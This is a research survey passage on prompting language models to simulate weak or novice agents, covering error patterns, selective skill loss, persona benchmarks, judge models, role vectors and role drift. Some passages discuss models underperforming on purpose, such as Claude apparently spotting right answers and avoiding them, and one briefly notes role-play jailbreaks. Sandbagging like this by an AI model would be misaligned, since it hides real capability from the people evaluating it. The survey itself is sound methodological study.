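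Spoiling affected the Pearson correlation less, lowering it only slightly from its value under the plain persona, probably because spoiling reduces every question's success rate by about the same proportion. The few questions that the model really gets wrong stay at the bottom, which is enough to maintain the Pearson correlation. The other questions, which the model nearly always got right, end up in random order. An experimenter who reported only the Pearson correlation could miss most of the damage.

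Llama virtually ignored the 65–70% prompt, while Gemini largely followed it and came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average. Gemini's Spearman correlation was 0.320, better than either version of the memory-limited simulator achieved on that model. So an instruction can produce errors in roughly the right places, at least if it asks for mistakes on the harder questions and the model complies. But 0.320 is far below the correlation of 0.845 between two groups of real pupils, and no higher than the correlation from random guessing.

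Across all six models, single-pass reading reduced the gap in average accuracy from 27–30 points to 3–13. It improved the match on item difficulty less, and the Pearson correlation fell slightly for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash. Targeted scanning had the highest Pearson correlation on every model, but its simulated pupils were still 23 to 28 points too accurate. So the method with the more realistic scores had the less realistic pattern of difficulty. Changing the number of facts didn't resolve this, because keeping more facts in single-pass reading moved the scores further from the pupils' while the correlation stayed level or rose.

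To find out why single-pass reading worked, Balog and Bakken had the model write down twelve important facts and then kept four at random. The random four worked about as well as the four the model judged best, so the benefit seems to come from how many facts the simulated pupil remembers rather than which ones.

Balog and Bakken claim that restricting the amount of information makes the results more like those of real pupils, but they don't claim that the simulator reads like a child. They note that a capable model picks out the important facts and paraphrases them accurately, whereas a real ten-year-old may remember a trivial detail, miss the point or get a fact wrong. The model can also still use its general knowledge of language to rule out implausible options. They also reduced every answer to right or wrong, so the study can't show whether the simulated pupils chose the same wrong options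 as the real ones.

### Weak writing with the wrong weaknesses

A model can be weak in many more ways in an essay than on a multiple-choice question. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) had models write school essays meant to earn a target set of marks, then graded them with an automated scorer trained on human marking. They measured agreement between the target and awarded marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The best prompting method reached 0.577 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.422 with GPT-5.4. Prompts controlled the content of an essay better than its organisation, wording and grammar.

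The researchers then compared 247 weak essays by real pupils with the same number from each of three simulators. One was Claude with a prompt describing strong and weak writers. The others were an open model trained on real essays, and the same kind of model after further training that rewarded it for hitting the target marks. Error counts are per 100 words:

| Feature | Real pupils | Claude, prompted | Trained on essays | Trained further with reward |
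|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Capitalisation errors | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Depth of sentence structure | 5.34 | 2.57 | 8.09 | 5.48 |

Claude would easily pass a manipulation check that counted only grammar errors. Yet it made about 19 times as many capitalisation errors as the pupils, and its sentences had half as many clauses. Claude wrote short, simple sentences and added surface errors to them, whereas real weak writers produced long, tangled ones. The trained models wrote sentences about as complex as the pupils' or more so, but made far too few mistakes.

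Claude may simply have been following its instructions. One of the prompts describes weak writers as making "frequent spelling and grammar errors in almost every sentence" and relying on simplistic sentence structures. Marking guides describe weak writing this way, and a model that takes such a description literally will exaggerate the features it names. The comparison also relies on software to detect errors, and nobody asked teachers whether the essays looked authentic.

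### When does the mismatch matter?

Some experiments need only wrong answers at a known rate. Someone testing whether a voting rule copes with a member who is wrong 35% of the time can corrupt that member's answers at random. This has advantages over a role prompt, because the experimenter sets the error rate exactly, knows which answers are false, and doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The write-up shouldn't call that member a novice, because the experiment tests a member with corrupted answers.

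Where a weak agent's errors fall can matter even in a purely numerical test. Suppose an experimenter pairs a strong agent with a weak one to see whether the pair does better than the strong agent alone. In the worked example, the strong agent misses 2 easy questions and 14 hard ones. If the weak agent is the same backbone with spoiled answers, and the backbone answers consistently, the weak agent misses all 16 of these questions and can never correct its partner. A separate agent with limited knowledge has the same overall score, with 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right. If its errors within each group are unrelated to its partner's, it will know the answer to about 7 of the 16, so discussion could improve the pair's score.

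The reverse problem arises when the experiment tests whether the strong agent resists bad advice. The agent with spoiled answers gives wrong advice on 31 easy questions and 39 hard ones, while the agent with limited knowledge gives it on 10 easy and 60 hard ones. Wrong advice is presumably easier to reject on an easy question, so random spoiling could make the strong agent look more resistant than it would be with a real novice.

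The kind of error matters most in teaching. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites research finding that pupils learn more from teachers who can predict the most common wrong answer. If simulated pupils make arbitrary errors, a human or artificial tutor trained on them may practise correcting misconceptions that no real pupil has. Test developers face a similar problem, because they need to know which questions real pupils will miss and which wrong options they will choose.

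Which errors are realistic also depends on whom the weak agent represents. If it represents a ten-year-old, the experimenter needs data from ten-year-olds. The experimenter should instead use a less capable AI model's answers to the same questions if the agent represents such a model working alongside a stronger one.

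## What can behaviour other than accuracy show?

Behaviour other than accuracy can show how much of what an agent does follows its role, including on tasks that never mention the role. It can't show that an instructed agent lacks knowledge, because the backbone model still contains it. These checks are useful mainly because many experimenters don't have the data to compare an agent's errors with those of real people.

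### Losing one skill and keeping the others

A pupil who struggles with fractions may be good at measurement, so an agent playing this pupil should lose accuracy only on fractions. Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026), in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*, tested whether prompts can produce this selective loss. They eventually want to give trainee teachers simulated pupils with known gaps to practise on.

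A list of ones and zeros describes each pupil, with 1 for a skill the pupil has kept and 0 for a skill the pupil has forgotten. The fourth-grade test covers four skills (measurement, whole numbers, fractions, and operations and algebra), which allows 16 different pupils. The fifth-grade test leaves out measurement, which allows 8. Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o played all 24 pupils, answering 100 four-option questions for each one.

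The main measure is the typical distance between the pupil that the prompt describes and the pupil that the model plays:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{(a_1 - k_1)^2 + (a_2 - k_2)^2 + \cdots + (a_K - k_K)^2}{K}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of skills, $k_i$ is the 1 or 0 for skill $i$, and $a_i$ is the agent's accuracy on that skill. A perfect score of 0 requires the agent to get every question right on the skills it keeps and every question wrong on the skills it has forgotten.

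A second measure captures collateral damage, the effect of forgetting skill $i$ on some other skill $j$:

$$\Delta_{ij} = A(s_j \mid k_i = 0) - A_0(s_j)$$

$A_0$ is the model's accuracy when it plays a pupil who has forgotten nothing. For example, if a model normally gets 96% of measurement questions right but 85% after the prompt tells it to forget fractions, the collateral damage is 11 points.

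Apartsin and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. One contained only instructions to answer correctly on kept skills and make consistent mistakes on forgotten ones, and another contained only examples of such answers. Both had errors between 0.46 and 0.59. This is poor, since an agent that got half the questions right on every skill would have an error of 0.5, and one that ignored the list of forgotten skills and got everything right would average about 0.66.

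Prompts that combined instructions with examples produced much lower errors, 0.08 in fourth grade and 0.12 in fifth. But not every model came that close to its target on every skill. GPT-4o still got 38% of fourth-grade fraction questions right when it was supposed to have forgotten fractions.

Claude was the most selective. On forgotten skills, its accuracy fell to 7.6% of its normal level in fourth grade and 16.2% in fifth, while accuracy on kept skills stayed near normal. Apartsin and colleagues compare accuracy on the kept skills with a statistical prediction, and don't report the collateral damage for each pair of skills. GPT-4o was 4 points below the prediction in fourth grade, and every other result was 4 to 20 points above it. A result 20 points above the prediction suggests that the prediction was poor, so the simpler comparison with normal accuracy is more convincing.

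Claude's scores on forgotten skills also suggest how it complied. Someone guessing among four options gets 25% right, and Claude got far fewer. On fourth-grade fractions it got none right. By the same reasoning that catches people who fake an impairment, Claude probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. Cacioli had suggested that larger models might do this, after finding that small ones mostly didn't. (A pupil with a firm misconception could also score below chance, if the wrong options happened to match it, but the researchers didn't give the models any misconceptions to follow.)

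Deliberately avoiding right answers even scores better on the error measure than real forgetting does. A pupil who had truly forgotten two of the four skills and guessed on those questions would have an error of 0.18, while an agent that knew every answer and deliberately avoided the right ones on the same questions would have an error of 0.

Selective loss is good evidence that a prompt controls where an agent fails, but weak evidence that the agent resembles someone with a gap in knowledge. An agent can show this pattern by sorting the questions by topic and giving wrong answers on some topics. The sorting is easy in this benchmark because each question tests a single skill. A measurement problem that also requires fractions would be a harder test, as would asking the agent to explain its answer.

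### Choices that nobody prompted

The pupils in that benchmark had a list of what to get wrong. People act on their traits without being reminded of them before each decision, and an agent that is really playing a role should do the same. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits.

To build a task, they pick a trait and search a collection of a million profiles for a synthetic person who has it. They put the whole profile into the system prompt, where the trait is one of hundreds of details. They then give the agent an everyday errand in which the trait should affect the outcome, without mentioning the trait or saying that this is a test.

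In one example, the trait is being vegan and the errand is choosing a meal. Huang and colleagues set up this errand on four kinds of interface:

- In a survey, the agent answers three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat. It passes only if all three choices are vegan. An agent choosing at random would pass $0.5^3$, or 12.5%, of the time.
- In a chat, the agent asks an assistant for dinner ideas, and the assistant keeps suggesting animal products, such as a single night of salmon. The agent has to keep refusing.
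- On a mock restaurant website, the agent places an order, and a program checks what it ordered.
- In a desktop app, the agent orders by looking at the screen and clicking, and a program again checks the order.

Programs perform 78.5% of the checks across the whole benchmark. An agent fails these checks if it orders beef lasagna, even if it has just written movingly about animal welfare.

The 20 models tested passed between 50.5% and 84.7% of tasks, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. But a pass on one interface doesn't guarantee a pass on another. The researchers ran six OpenAI models on 140 single-trait scenarios that existed in all four versions. The share of scenarios a model passed in every version ranged from 37.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 64.3% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Luna passed the survey version of 120 scenarios but failed the desktop version of 37 of them.

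The lower figures partly reflect that passing four tests is harder than passing one. Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of scenarios on each interface. It passed 64.3% on all four, compared with the 52% expected if its failures on the four had been unrelated. Chance also affects the results. When Huang and colleagues ran two other models three times on the same tasks, pairs of runs agreed on 74% to 92% of them, depending on the model and interface.

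Results on tasks that test several traits together need similar caution. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of tasks with one trait and 45.7% of tasks with several. This drop doesn't show that combining traits made each one harder to maintain, because three independent checks that each had a 74.4% chance of success would all succeed only 41% of the time.

#### Skills that the character shouldn't have

Huang and colleagues illustrate capability intrusion with a persona in elementary school who spontaneously solves a problem with formal algebra, but they don't report how often this happens. They attribute such errors to the model's inability to suppress what it learned in training. That explanation is too broad, given how far Claude's accuracy fell when its prompt listed the skills to lose. The model may be able to avoid using algebra but fail to apply "this person is nine" to the task it is given.

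The benchmark gives direct evidence of models failing to apply a trait in this way. In one task, a persona sceptical of social media had to choose apps for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 operated the device without trouble but installed apps for sharing photos and following public feeds. GPT-6 Sol instead chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app that requested few permissions.

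Most of the traits are tastes and habits, though, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often agents show forbidden skills. Its category for areas of expertise has as few as 22 scored trials per model, compared with at least 460 for tastes in media.

A high score may also partly reflect what models do by default. The 12.5% figure is for an agent that picks at random, but a model without a persona doesn't choose blindly and might prefer the chickpea curry. In the study of story characters, the model's default choice already suited the persona in three-quarters of cases. The leaderboard has no results for models without personas, so we can't tell how much of the 84.7% comes from the persona. This is less of a problem for a weak agent, because a strong model gets things right by default and the role requires it to get things wrong.

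### Asking another model to judge

Programs can check whether an order contains meat, but they can't easily check whether an explanation sounds like a novice's, so researchers usually give this job to another language model. In the basic version, this judge reads the persona, the conversation so far and the agent's reply, then scores the reply from 1 (clearly inconsistent with the persona) to 5 (clearly consistent).

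The method costs little to run and works on any text, but the scores depend on more than the reply. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that results changed with the judge model, the randomness of its sampling, and whether the scale had five points or seven. Judges also gave high scores to replies that suited the conversation but not the character. This is a serious weakness for checking roles, because a strong model's replies are nearly always fluent and relevant, whatever character it is playing.

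#### What PRISM changes

Li and colleagues propose a method called PRISM, which replaces the single score with three narrower questions about a reply:

- *Task framing* is what the speaker seems to be trying to do.
- *Interpersonal stance* is how the speaker relates to the other person.
- *Linguistic style* is how the speaker uses language.

For each one, the judge chooses between three descriptions, one for a reply that fits the persona, one for a reply whose fit is unclear, and one for a reply that doesn't fit. For a very agreeable persona, for instance, the descriptions for interpersonal stance are roughly "warm and accommodating", "hard to tell" and "blunt".

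PRISM doesn't use the judge's final choice. It uses the probability that the judge model assigns to each description, rescaled so that the three add up to one. The score for a reply $r$ in a conversation $c$ is the average probability of the fitting description:

$$S(c,r) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} q_d(\text{fits} \mid c, r)$$

If the judge gives the fitting description a probability of 0.9 for task framing, 0.7 for stance and 0.5 for style, the reply scores 0.7. The separate values show that style is the weakest part. Calculating them requires access to the model's probabilities, so PRISM is easiest to use with open models.

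To compare PRISM with direct scoring, Li and colleagues built a difficult test in which each matching persona and reply is scored alongside two near misses. A near miss pairs the reply with a different personality trait, or the persona with a reply written for another trait. The judge succeeds if it gives the true match the highest score. With direct scoring, Llama-3.1 succeeded in 3.9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 44.6%, rising to 46.6% when GPT-5.4 first considered the same three aspects. PRISM succeeded in 60.3% of cases using Llama and 68.2% using Qwen2.5.

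These figures exaggerate the advantage. Ranking the three pairs at random would succeed a third of the time, so bad judgement alone can't explain Llama's 3.9%. The test counts a tie for first place as a failure. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often produce ties, while an average of probabilities almost never will.

Li and colleagues also report a measure that compares the true match with one near miss at a time and gives half credit for ties. On this measure, PRISM raised Llama from 58.3 to 75.9 and Qwen from 71.7 to 80.9. But GPT-5.4 with direct scoring reached 79.1, almost the same as Qwen with PRISM. On a separate test with fictional characters such as Pinocchio, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, 93.6 to 91.1.

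It is also debatable whether the supposedly wrong replies are wrong. In one example, the persona is very agreeable, and the near miss is a reply written for an extravert, who thanks a friend warmly and offers to take him out to dinner. Many readers would call that agreeable. Three graduate students who rated a sample of the difficult cases put the true match first only 75% of the time.

#### Judges and weak agents

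None of PRISM's three aspects covers competence. An agent that uses short words, sounds unsure and asks its partner for help could score highly on all of them while getting every answer right. Direct scoring can have the same problem. GPT-4o rated o1's strong and weak pupils as clearly different although they were equally accurate.

An experimenter could add a fourth question about whether the reply shows knowledge that the character shouldn't have. To answer it, the judge would need an answer key or a list of that knowledge, like the "unknowns" in PersonaChatBench. Without one, the judge would have to rely on its own idea of a novice, which may come from much the same training data as the agent's.

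### Looking inside the model

A role could affect a model's internal activations even when it barely changes the answers. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues looked for effects of roles on activations, using the two small open models and the occupational roles described earlier.

The activations during an answer reflect the question and the model's general habits as well as the role. To isolate the role, they had the model answer the same question under its role prompt and its default prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

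$$\tilde{h}_{r,i} = h_{r,i} - h_{\text{default},i}$$

Here $h_{r,i}$ is the model's average activation while it answers question $i$ in role $r$. They took this difference for 90 questions, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from other fields, and averaged the results so that both groups counted equally. This average is a *role vector*, a direction in activation space that represents the difference the role prompt makes.

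This check isn't fully independent of the model's answers, because the researchers used only answers that a judge model had scored at least 2 out of 3 for playing the role. In a small check of the judge, one researcher compared 50 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on 77.6% of those where one answer seemed better.

The role vectors were consistent. The researchers built each one 30 times from separate runs, and every version was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. This held even for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who would give similar answers to many questions.

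#### Present inside, barely visible outside

On questions outside a role's field, answers were fully in role at most 35% of the time, whichever method the researchers used to assign the role. The activations during those answers still distinguished the roles. Vectors built only from outside questions matched the correct role in all six cases for Qwen and in five of six for Llama, with the cashier as the exception. A reader who saw only the answers could wrongly conclude that the model had dropped its role.

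Llama's role vectors were about as consistent as Qwen's, but adding them to Llama's activations had little effect on its behaviour. Its share of successful answers rose by 7 points at temperature zero and by no detectable amount at higher temperatures. Qwen's share rose by between 16 and 23 points at the same temperatures.

To test whether roles were the problem, the researchers built a vector for answering in French. Adding it made Qwen write clear French in 76.7% of its answers. Llama's language shifted too, but its answers became incoherent, and none counted as a success. This suggests that Llama responded badly to added vectors in general, at least with this method. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note that other researchers have steered the same model with a different method. Finding a consistent internal direction for a role therefore doesn't prove that steering the model along it will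 produce the role.

#### Thirty turns

The researchers also tested whether adding a role vector would make a role last longer than a prompt does. They ran 18 conversations of 30 turns with each method, and a judge scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role:

| Model and method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen, vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
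| Qwen, both | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama, prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama, vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama, both | 2.44 | 2.24 |

All six average scores fell, which is a form of role drift. Qwen started highest when the prompt and vector were used together, but almost none of that lead remained by the end. Qwen's scores fell more slowly with the vector alone than with the prompt alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.071). Llama's scores also fell more slowly with the vector alone, but they started lower and had less room to fall. With 18 conversations per method, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

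#### What a vector for weakness would show

This study didn't test a weak role, so it is unknown whether "weak at biology" would produce an equally consistent vector. It might well, since even an instruction to write in French produced a usable one in Qwen. But the vector would show only that the instruction had a consistent effect inside the model, not that the model's knowledge of enzymes had become unavailable. The vector also might not be specific to weakness, because 36% to 84% of each role vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six roles.

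A more useful test would look for the correct answer in the model's activations while the agent gives a wrong one. Finding the correct answer there would be evidence that the agent was withholding it. The test requires access to the activations, which rules out models available only through a website or API.

### Which checks are independent of the instruction?

An agent could pass some of these checks just by carrying out or repeating its role text. Whether it can depends on how much the task reminds it of the role, and on what the experimenter compares its behaviour with:

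| Check | Does the task mention the weakness? | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent about its own ability | Yes | The role text |
| Selective loss | Yes, the prompt lists the skills to lose | The same list |
| Judge model | Not necessarily | The role text, as the judge interprets it |
| Activations | Not necessarily | The same model without the role text |
| Unprompted choices | No | The choice that the trait implies |
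| Error patterns | Not necessarily | Answers from real people |

Asking the agent about its own ability is the weakest check. If its prompt says it is bad at biology, an answer that agrees shows only that it can repeat the prompt. Selective loss requires more, because the agent has to work out which skill each question needs. But it still tests whether the agent follows instructions, since the experimenter supplies the list of weak skills and then marks the agent against it.

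A judge model doesn't provide an independent standard either, because it scores the agent's behaviour against the same description the agent was given. If the description is a caricature of a novice, an agent that acts it out will get full marks. The essays that Claude filled with capitalisation errors might have done well on such a test. The activation check compares the model with itself, so it can show that the role text had an effect, but not that the effect resembles weakness.

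Unprompted choices are harder to fake, because the agent has to notice that its role matters. They are also easy to judge when the trait is being vegan, since anyone can tell whether an order contains meat. Weakness at fractions is much harder to judge, because a weak pupil still gets some fraction problems right. The experimenter again needs human data, this time on how often real pupils fail at the task and what mistakes they make.

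The most independent check would therefore use a task that doesn't mention the weakness and compare the agent's results with those of real people. None of these studies did this for a weak role. For example, an experimenter could ask an agent that is supposedly weak at fractions to plan a dinner for six from a recipe that serves four, then compare its shopping list with lists written by pupils who did badly on a fractions test. If the agent fails the test but scales three-quarters of a cup of flour correctly every time, it is probably only choosing wrong answers on tests.

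## Does the role hold during a conversation with other agents?

An agent that keeps its role on isolated questions can still lose it when talking to other agents. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found that agents adopted their partner's role in 2% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model and what the agents were negotiating.

An accuracy check samples answers from $P_\theta(a \mid r, q)$, where $r$ is the role text and $q$ the question. In the experiment itself, the agent answers from

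$$P_\theta(a \mid r, m_1, \ldots, m_t, q)$$

where $m_1$ to $m_t$ are the messages so far. The role text hasn't changed, but it is now a few sentences at the top of a growing conversation. If the partner is a strong agent, the messages also contain correct answers, explanations and corrections, all of which make a correct reply more likely.

### Drift away from the system prompt

*Role drift* is the weakening of an assigned role as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" and an instruction to be very happy. At each round, they replaced the partner's latest message with a probe question, and a short program scored the agent's answer from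 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the program's confidence that the answer was in French.

In 200 conversations between agents given random pairs of prompts from a set of 100, the agents gradually stopped following their own instructions. They also began to follow their partner's instructions, although they had seen only its messages, not its prompt.

Li and colleagues suspect that agents drift from their roles because the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Attention here means the weight a model gives to each earlier word when it produces a new one. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the system prompt's share of this weight stayed roughly level while the agent was speaking and dropped sharply between its turns. This is only a correlation, but forcing the model to put more weight on the prompt reduced drift, though it also lowered accuracy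 on MMLU somewhat.

Repeating the system prompt before the partner's messages also helped, especially in later rounds, and is much easier. An experimenter who does this with a weak agent should rerun the accuracy check with the repeated prompt, because repeating "you are weak at biology" may change its effect.

These were old models, but some newer ones drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions, and some drifted substantially from the usual assistant persona. Compacting the conversation history did not reliably reverse the drift. It mostly affected tone and how the models described themselves, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent's accuracy would change.

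### The pull of the default Assistant

An agent can drift toward its partner or back toward the character the model plays by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where that default character lies among others. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, recorded the average activations for each role, and then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

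In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant close to the consultants' end. The researchers therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*, which runs from the average role to the default Assistant. In two of the models, the fool was among the roles least similar to the Assistant. A weak agent may therefore start far from the default, although a fool and a novice are not quite the same role.

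To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on the position of its previous reply.

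Technical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept models at the Assistant end, and a partner's request for help with a quiz question is that kind of message. Such requests might therefore pull a weak agent out of its role and back toward the default Assistant. But Lu and colleagues gave the models no system prompt in these conversations, so they measured departures from the default Assistant, not whether a model playing an assigned character returns to it.

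They also stopped the departures by preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end. This cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on their tests. The same formula can impose a limit in the other direction, which might stop a novice from turning back into the Assistant, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Giving in to other agents

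Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, recorded agents' private opinions before and after a discussion. They assigned different nationalities to copies of GPT-3.5-turbo and had groups of five discuss international questions, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. They excluded agents whose first private answer didn't fit survey results from their assigned country, so every participant had passed a role check on its own before the discussion.

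When one agent disagreed with the other four, it changed its private answer after 46% of debates, and 88% of those changes were to the majority's answer. But 31% of the majority members in the same groups also changed theirs, and even when all five had agreed beforehand, 15% changed. Some of the switching is therefore probably random, and peer pressure accounts for only part of the 46%.

Baltaji and colleagues write in their abstract that agents were less consistent when told to debate than when told to collaborate. Several of their results suggest the opposite. Lone dissenters changed their private answers more often after collaborating (51%) than after debating, and agents claimed the wrong nationality about once in 200 messages when collaborating but much less often when debating.

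Shekkizhar and colleagues studied a more complete loss of role, in which a customer agent starts to talk or act like the seller, or the reverse. They ran over 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel rooms, cars and supplies, and used GPT-4o to detect when this happened. Its judgments matched human judgments in 91% of a sample of 150. When GPT-4o was itself an agent, it lost its role in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. GPT-5 lost its role in at most 10% of conversations in every setting.

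The researchers looked for lost roles only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal, so every failure they counted came from a conversation that had apparently succeeded. The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, so a short exchange might end before it happens. Telling agents explicitly to represent only their own side did not solve the problem. Requiring them to state their role in a separate field with every message reduced the rate of lost roles to 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested.

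Agents kept their roles better in conversations between a doctor and a patient. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in knowledge and authority may help them stay in role. If so, an expert and a novice might also keep their roles better than a buyer and a seller. They add that slips are harder to identify in such conversations. A patient who sounds well informed after talking to a doctor may have learned the information from the doctor.

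#### A starting point, not an anchor

A persona can change an agent's starting position without making the agent harder to sway. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and asked them about 450 policy dilemmas. The prompt also included the user's political identity, their opinion, both or neither. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

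The persona explained 11% to 25% of the variation in the replies' political position. The presence of a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved that position. If competence works the same way, an agent with a weak role would start at 65% accuracy and be as easy to influence as an agent without a role. The analogy is loose because the study measured political views in single replies.

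Some agents that appear to abandon their role are following it. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private objection to a policy went along with it in public 55% to 65% of the time, but their system prompt had told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested agents without assigned beliefs. The agents completed factual statements alone, then again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer. The share that switched to the peers' answer ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a single peer, the usual number in a strong–weak pair, at most 10% switched.

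Ni and Zou also looked in the models' activations for a reasoning step that the agents left unstated. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to identify the country as Spain. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the wrong capital still represented the original country, strongly in one model and more weakly in the other two. An agent's agreement with its partner is therefore poor evidence that the model has stopped computing its original answer.

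### From 65% to 90%

Suppose that the weak agent in the worked example gets 130 of the 200 questions right alone (65%), but 180 right after reading its partner's answers (90%). The agent may have lost its role and started answering as the backbone, which gets 92% right by itself. It may instead have learned from its partner's explanations, as a good novice would. Or it may have copied the answers without understanding them, which novices also do. (The backbone already knew most of the answers, so "learning" here means behaving like someone who learns.)

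In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), simulated pupils solved a mathematics problem in 98.1% of 106 scenarios without a persona, in 6.6% with a persona that had a misconception, and in 81.3% when that persona also received tutoring. The paper attributes the recovery to the tutoring. The drop to 6.6% is good evidence that the persona took hold at first, but a model that dropped its misconception as soon as a tutor objected would produce the same recovery.

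*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated pupils corrected their answers at similarly high rates whether the feedback addressed their misconception, addressed a different one, or only told them they were wrong. Someone who was learning should benefit most from the relevant feedback.

The last kind of feedback is easy to use with the weak agent. Suppose the partner says only "that's wrong" about each of the 70 questions the agent missed. Three options remain for each, so a novice who guesses will get about 23 right, with a standard deviation of about 4, which brings the total to roughly 153, or 77%. Partial knowledge could raise the score somewhat. But an agent that gets 50 of the 70 right, and so reaches 90%, has almost certainly used knowledge that its role should lack.

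#### Private answers before and after

The experimenter should record the agent's private answer to each question before and after the exchange, because gains on some questions offset losses on others in the total score. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, did this with groups of three agents solving logic puzzles. In groups of Qwen3-14B, 54.5% of agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one, but 62.0% of those that began with the right answer lost it. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 39.3% and 12.2%. The average score, which gave credit for partly correct answers, rose for both models.

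Tak and colleagues also labelled some agents teachers and others students. The teachers did not simply dominate the discussion, which could even lead a teacher to abandon a correct answer. Experimenters should therefore record the strong agent's private answers too.

With a good partner, these records still can't show whether the weak agent copied its partner or lost its role. If the partner gives the answers that the backbone gave under the neutral prompt, it is right on 58 of the questions that the weak agent missed and wrong on only 4 that the weak agent got right. Copying the partner and losing the role would then lead to almost the same answers.

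A deliberately wrong partner creates the missing cases. On a random set of questions, the experimenter scripts the partner to argue for a wrong option. After some exchanges with a normal partner, the experimenter also asks new questions without any help. The three explanations predict different results:

| Trial | Copying | Learning | Lost role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, partner right | High | High | High |
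| Same question, partner wrong | Close to 0% | Below 65% | Close to the backbone's score |
| New question on the same topic, no help | About 65% | Above 65% | About 92% |
| New question on another topic, no help | About 65% | About 65% | About 92% |

A model without a role can also follow bad advice, so the backbone needs a separate trial, with a neutral prompt and the same wrong messages, to measure its score when its partner is wrong. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures this tendency under maximum pressure, with seven peers all giving the same wrong answer. One scripted partner would better match an experiment with two agents.

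#### Measuring without interfering

The private questions can change the agent's behaviour. When Ni and Zou hid agents' own earlier answers from them, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to their peers rose from 8% to 89%. Leaving private answers in the agent's history may therefore make it less likely to give in than it would be in the main experiment. An experimenter can avoid this by asking each private question in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, much as Li and colleagues did with their probes about French.

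The copy must keep the partner's earlier messages. The agent's weights don't change during the conversation, so without those messages it would score about 65% again, even if it had learned a great deal or lost its role completely.

The same method works for behaviour other than accuracy. *SPASM* (2026) asks a persona about its motivations before and during a conversation, then measures how much the meaning of its answers has changed. This measurement can't show whether the answers changed because the persona learned something or because it lost its role.

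If the agent answers all 200 questions in one long conversation, the answers it gives privately before each exchange are especially useful, because its partner hasn't yet discussed the question. Suppose 65% of these answers are correct over the first 50 questions and 85% over the last 50. If the questions are in random order and cover unrelated topics, learning is unlikely to explain the rise, and the role has probably worn off. With only 50 questions in each group, the rise is about 2.4 standard errors, so the experimenter should repeat the conversation several times with the questions in different orders.

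## How does instructed weakness compare with weakness built in by other means?

An instructed weak agent can return to full ability in the middle of a conversation because the instruction does not remove any of its backbone model's abilities. Experimenters can instead use a less capable model, train a model on errors, withhold information or replace the agent's messages. These methods control parts of the weakness that an instruction does not. But each also changes something besides competence, so the experimenter still has to check the result.

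### Rewriting the agent or its messages

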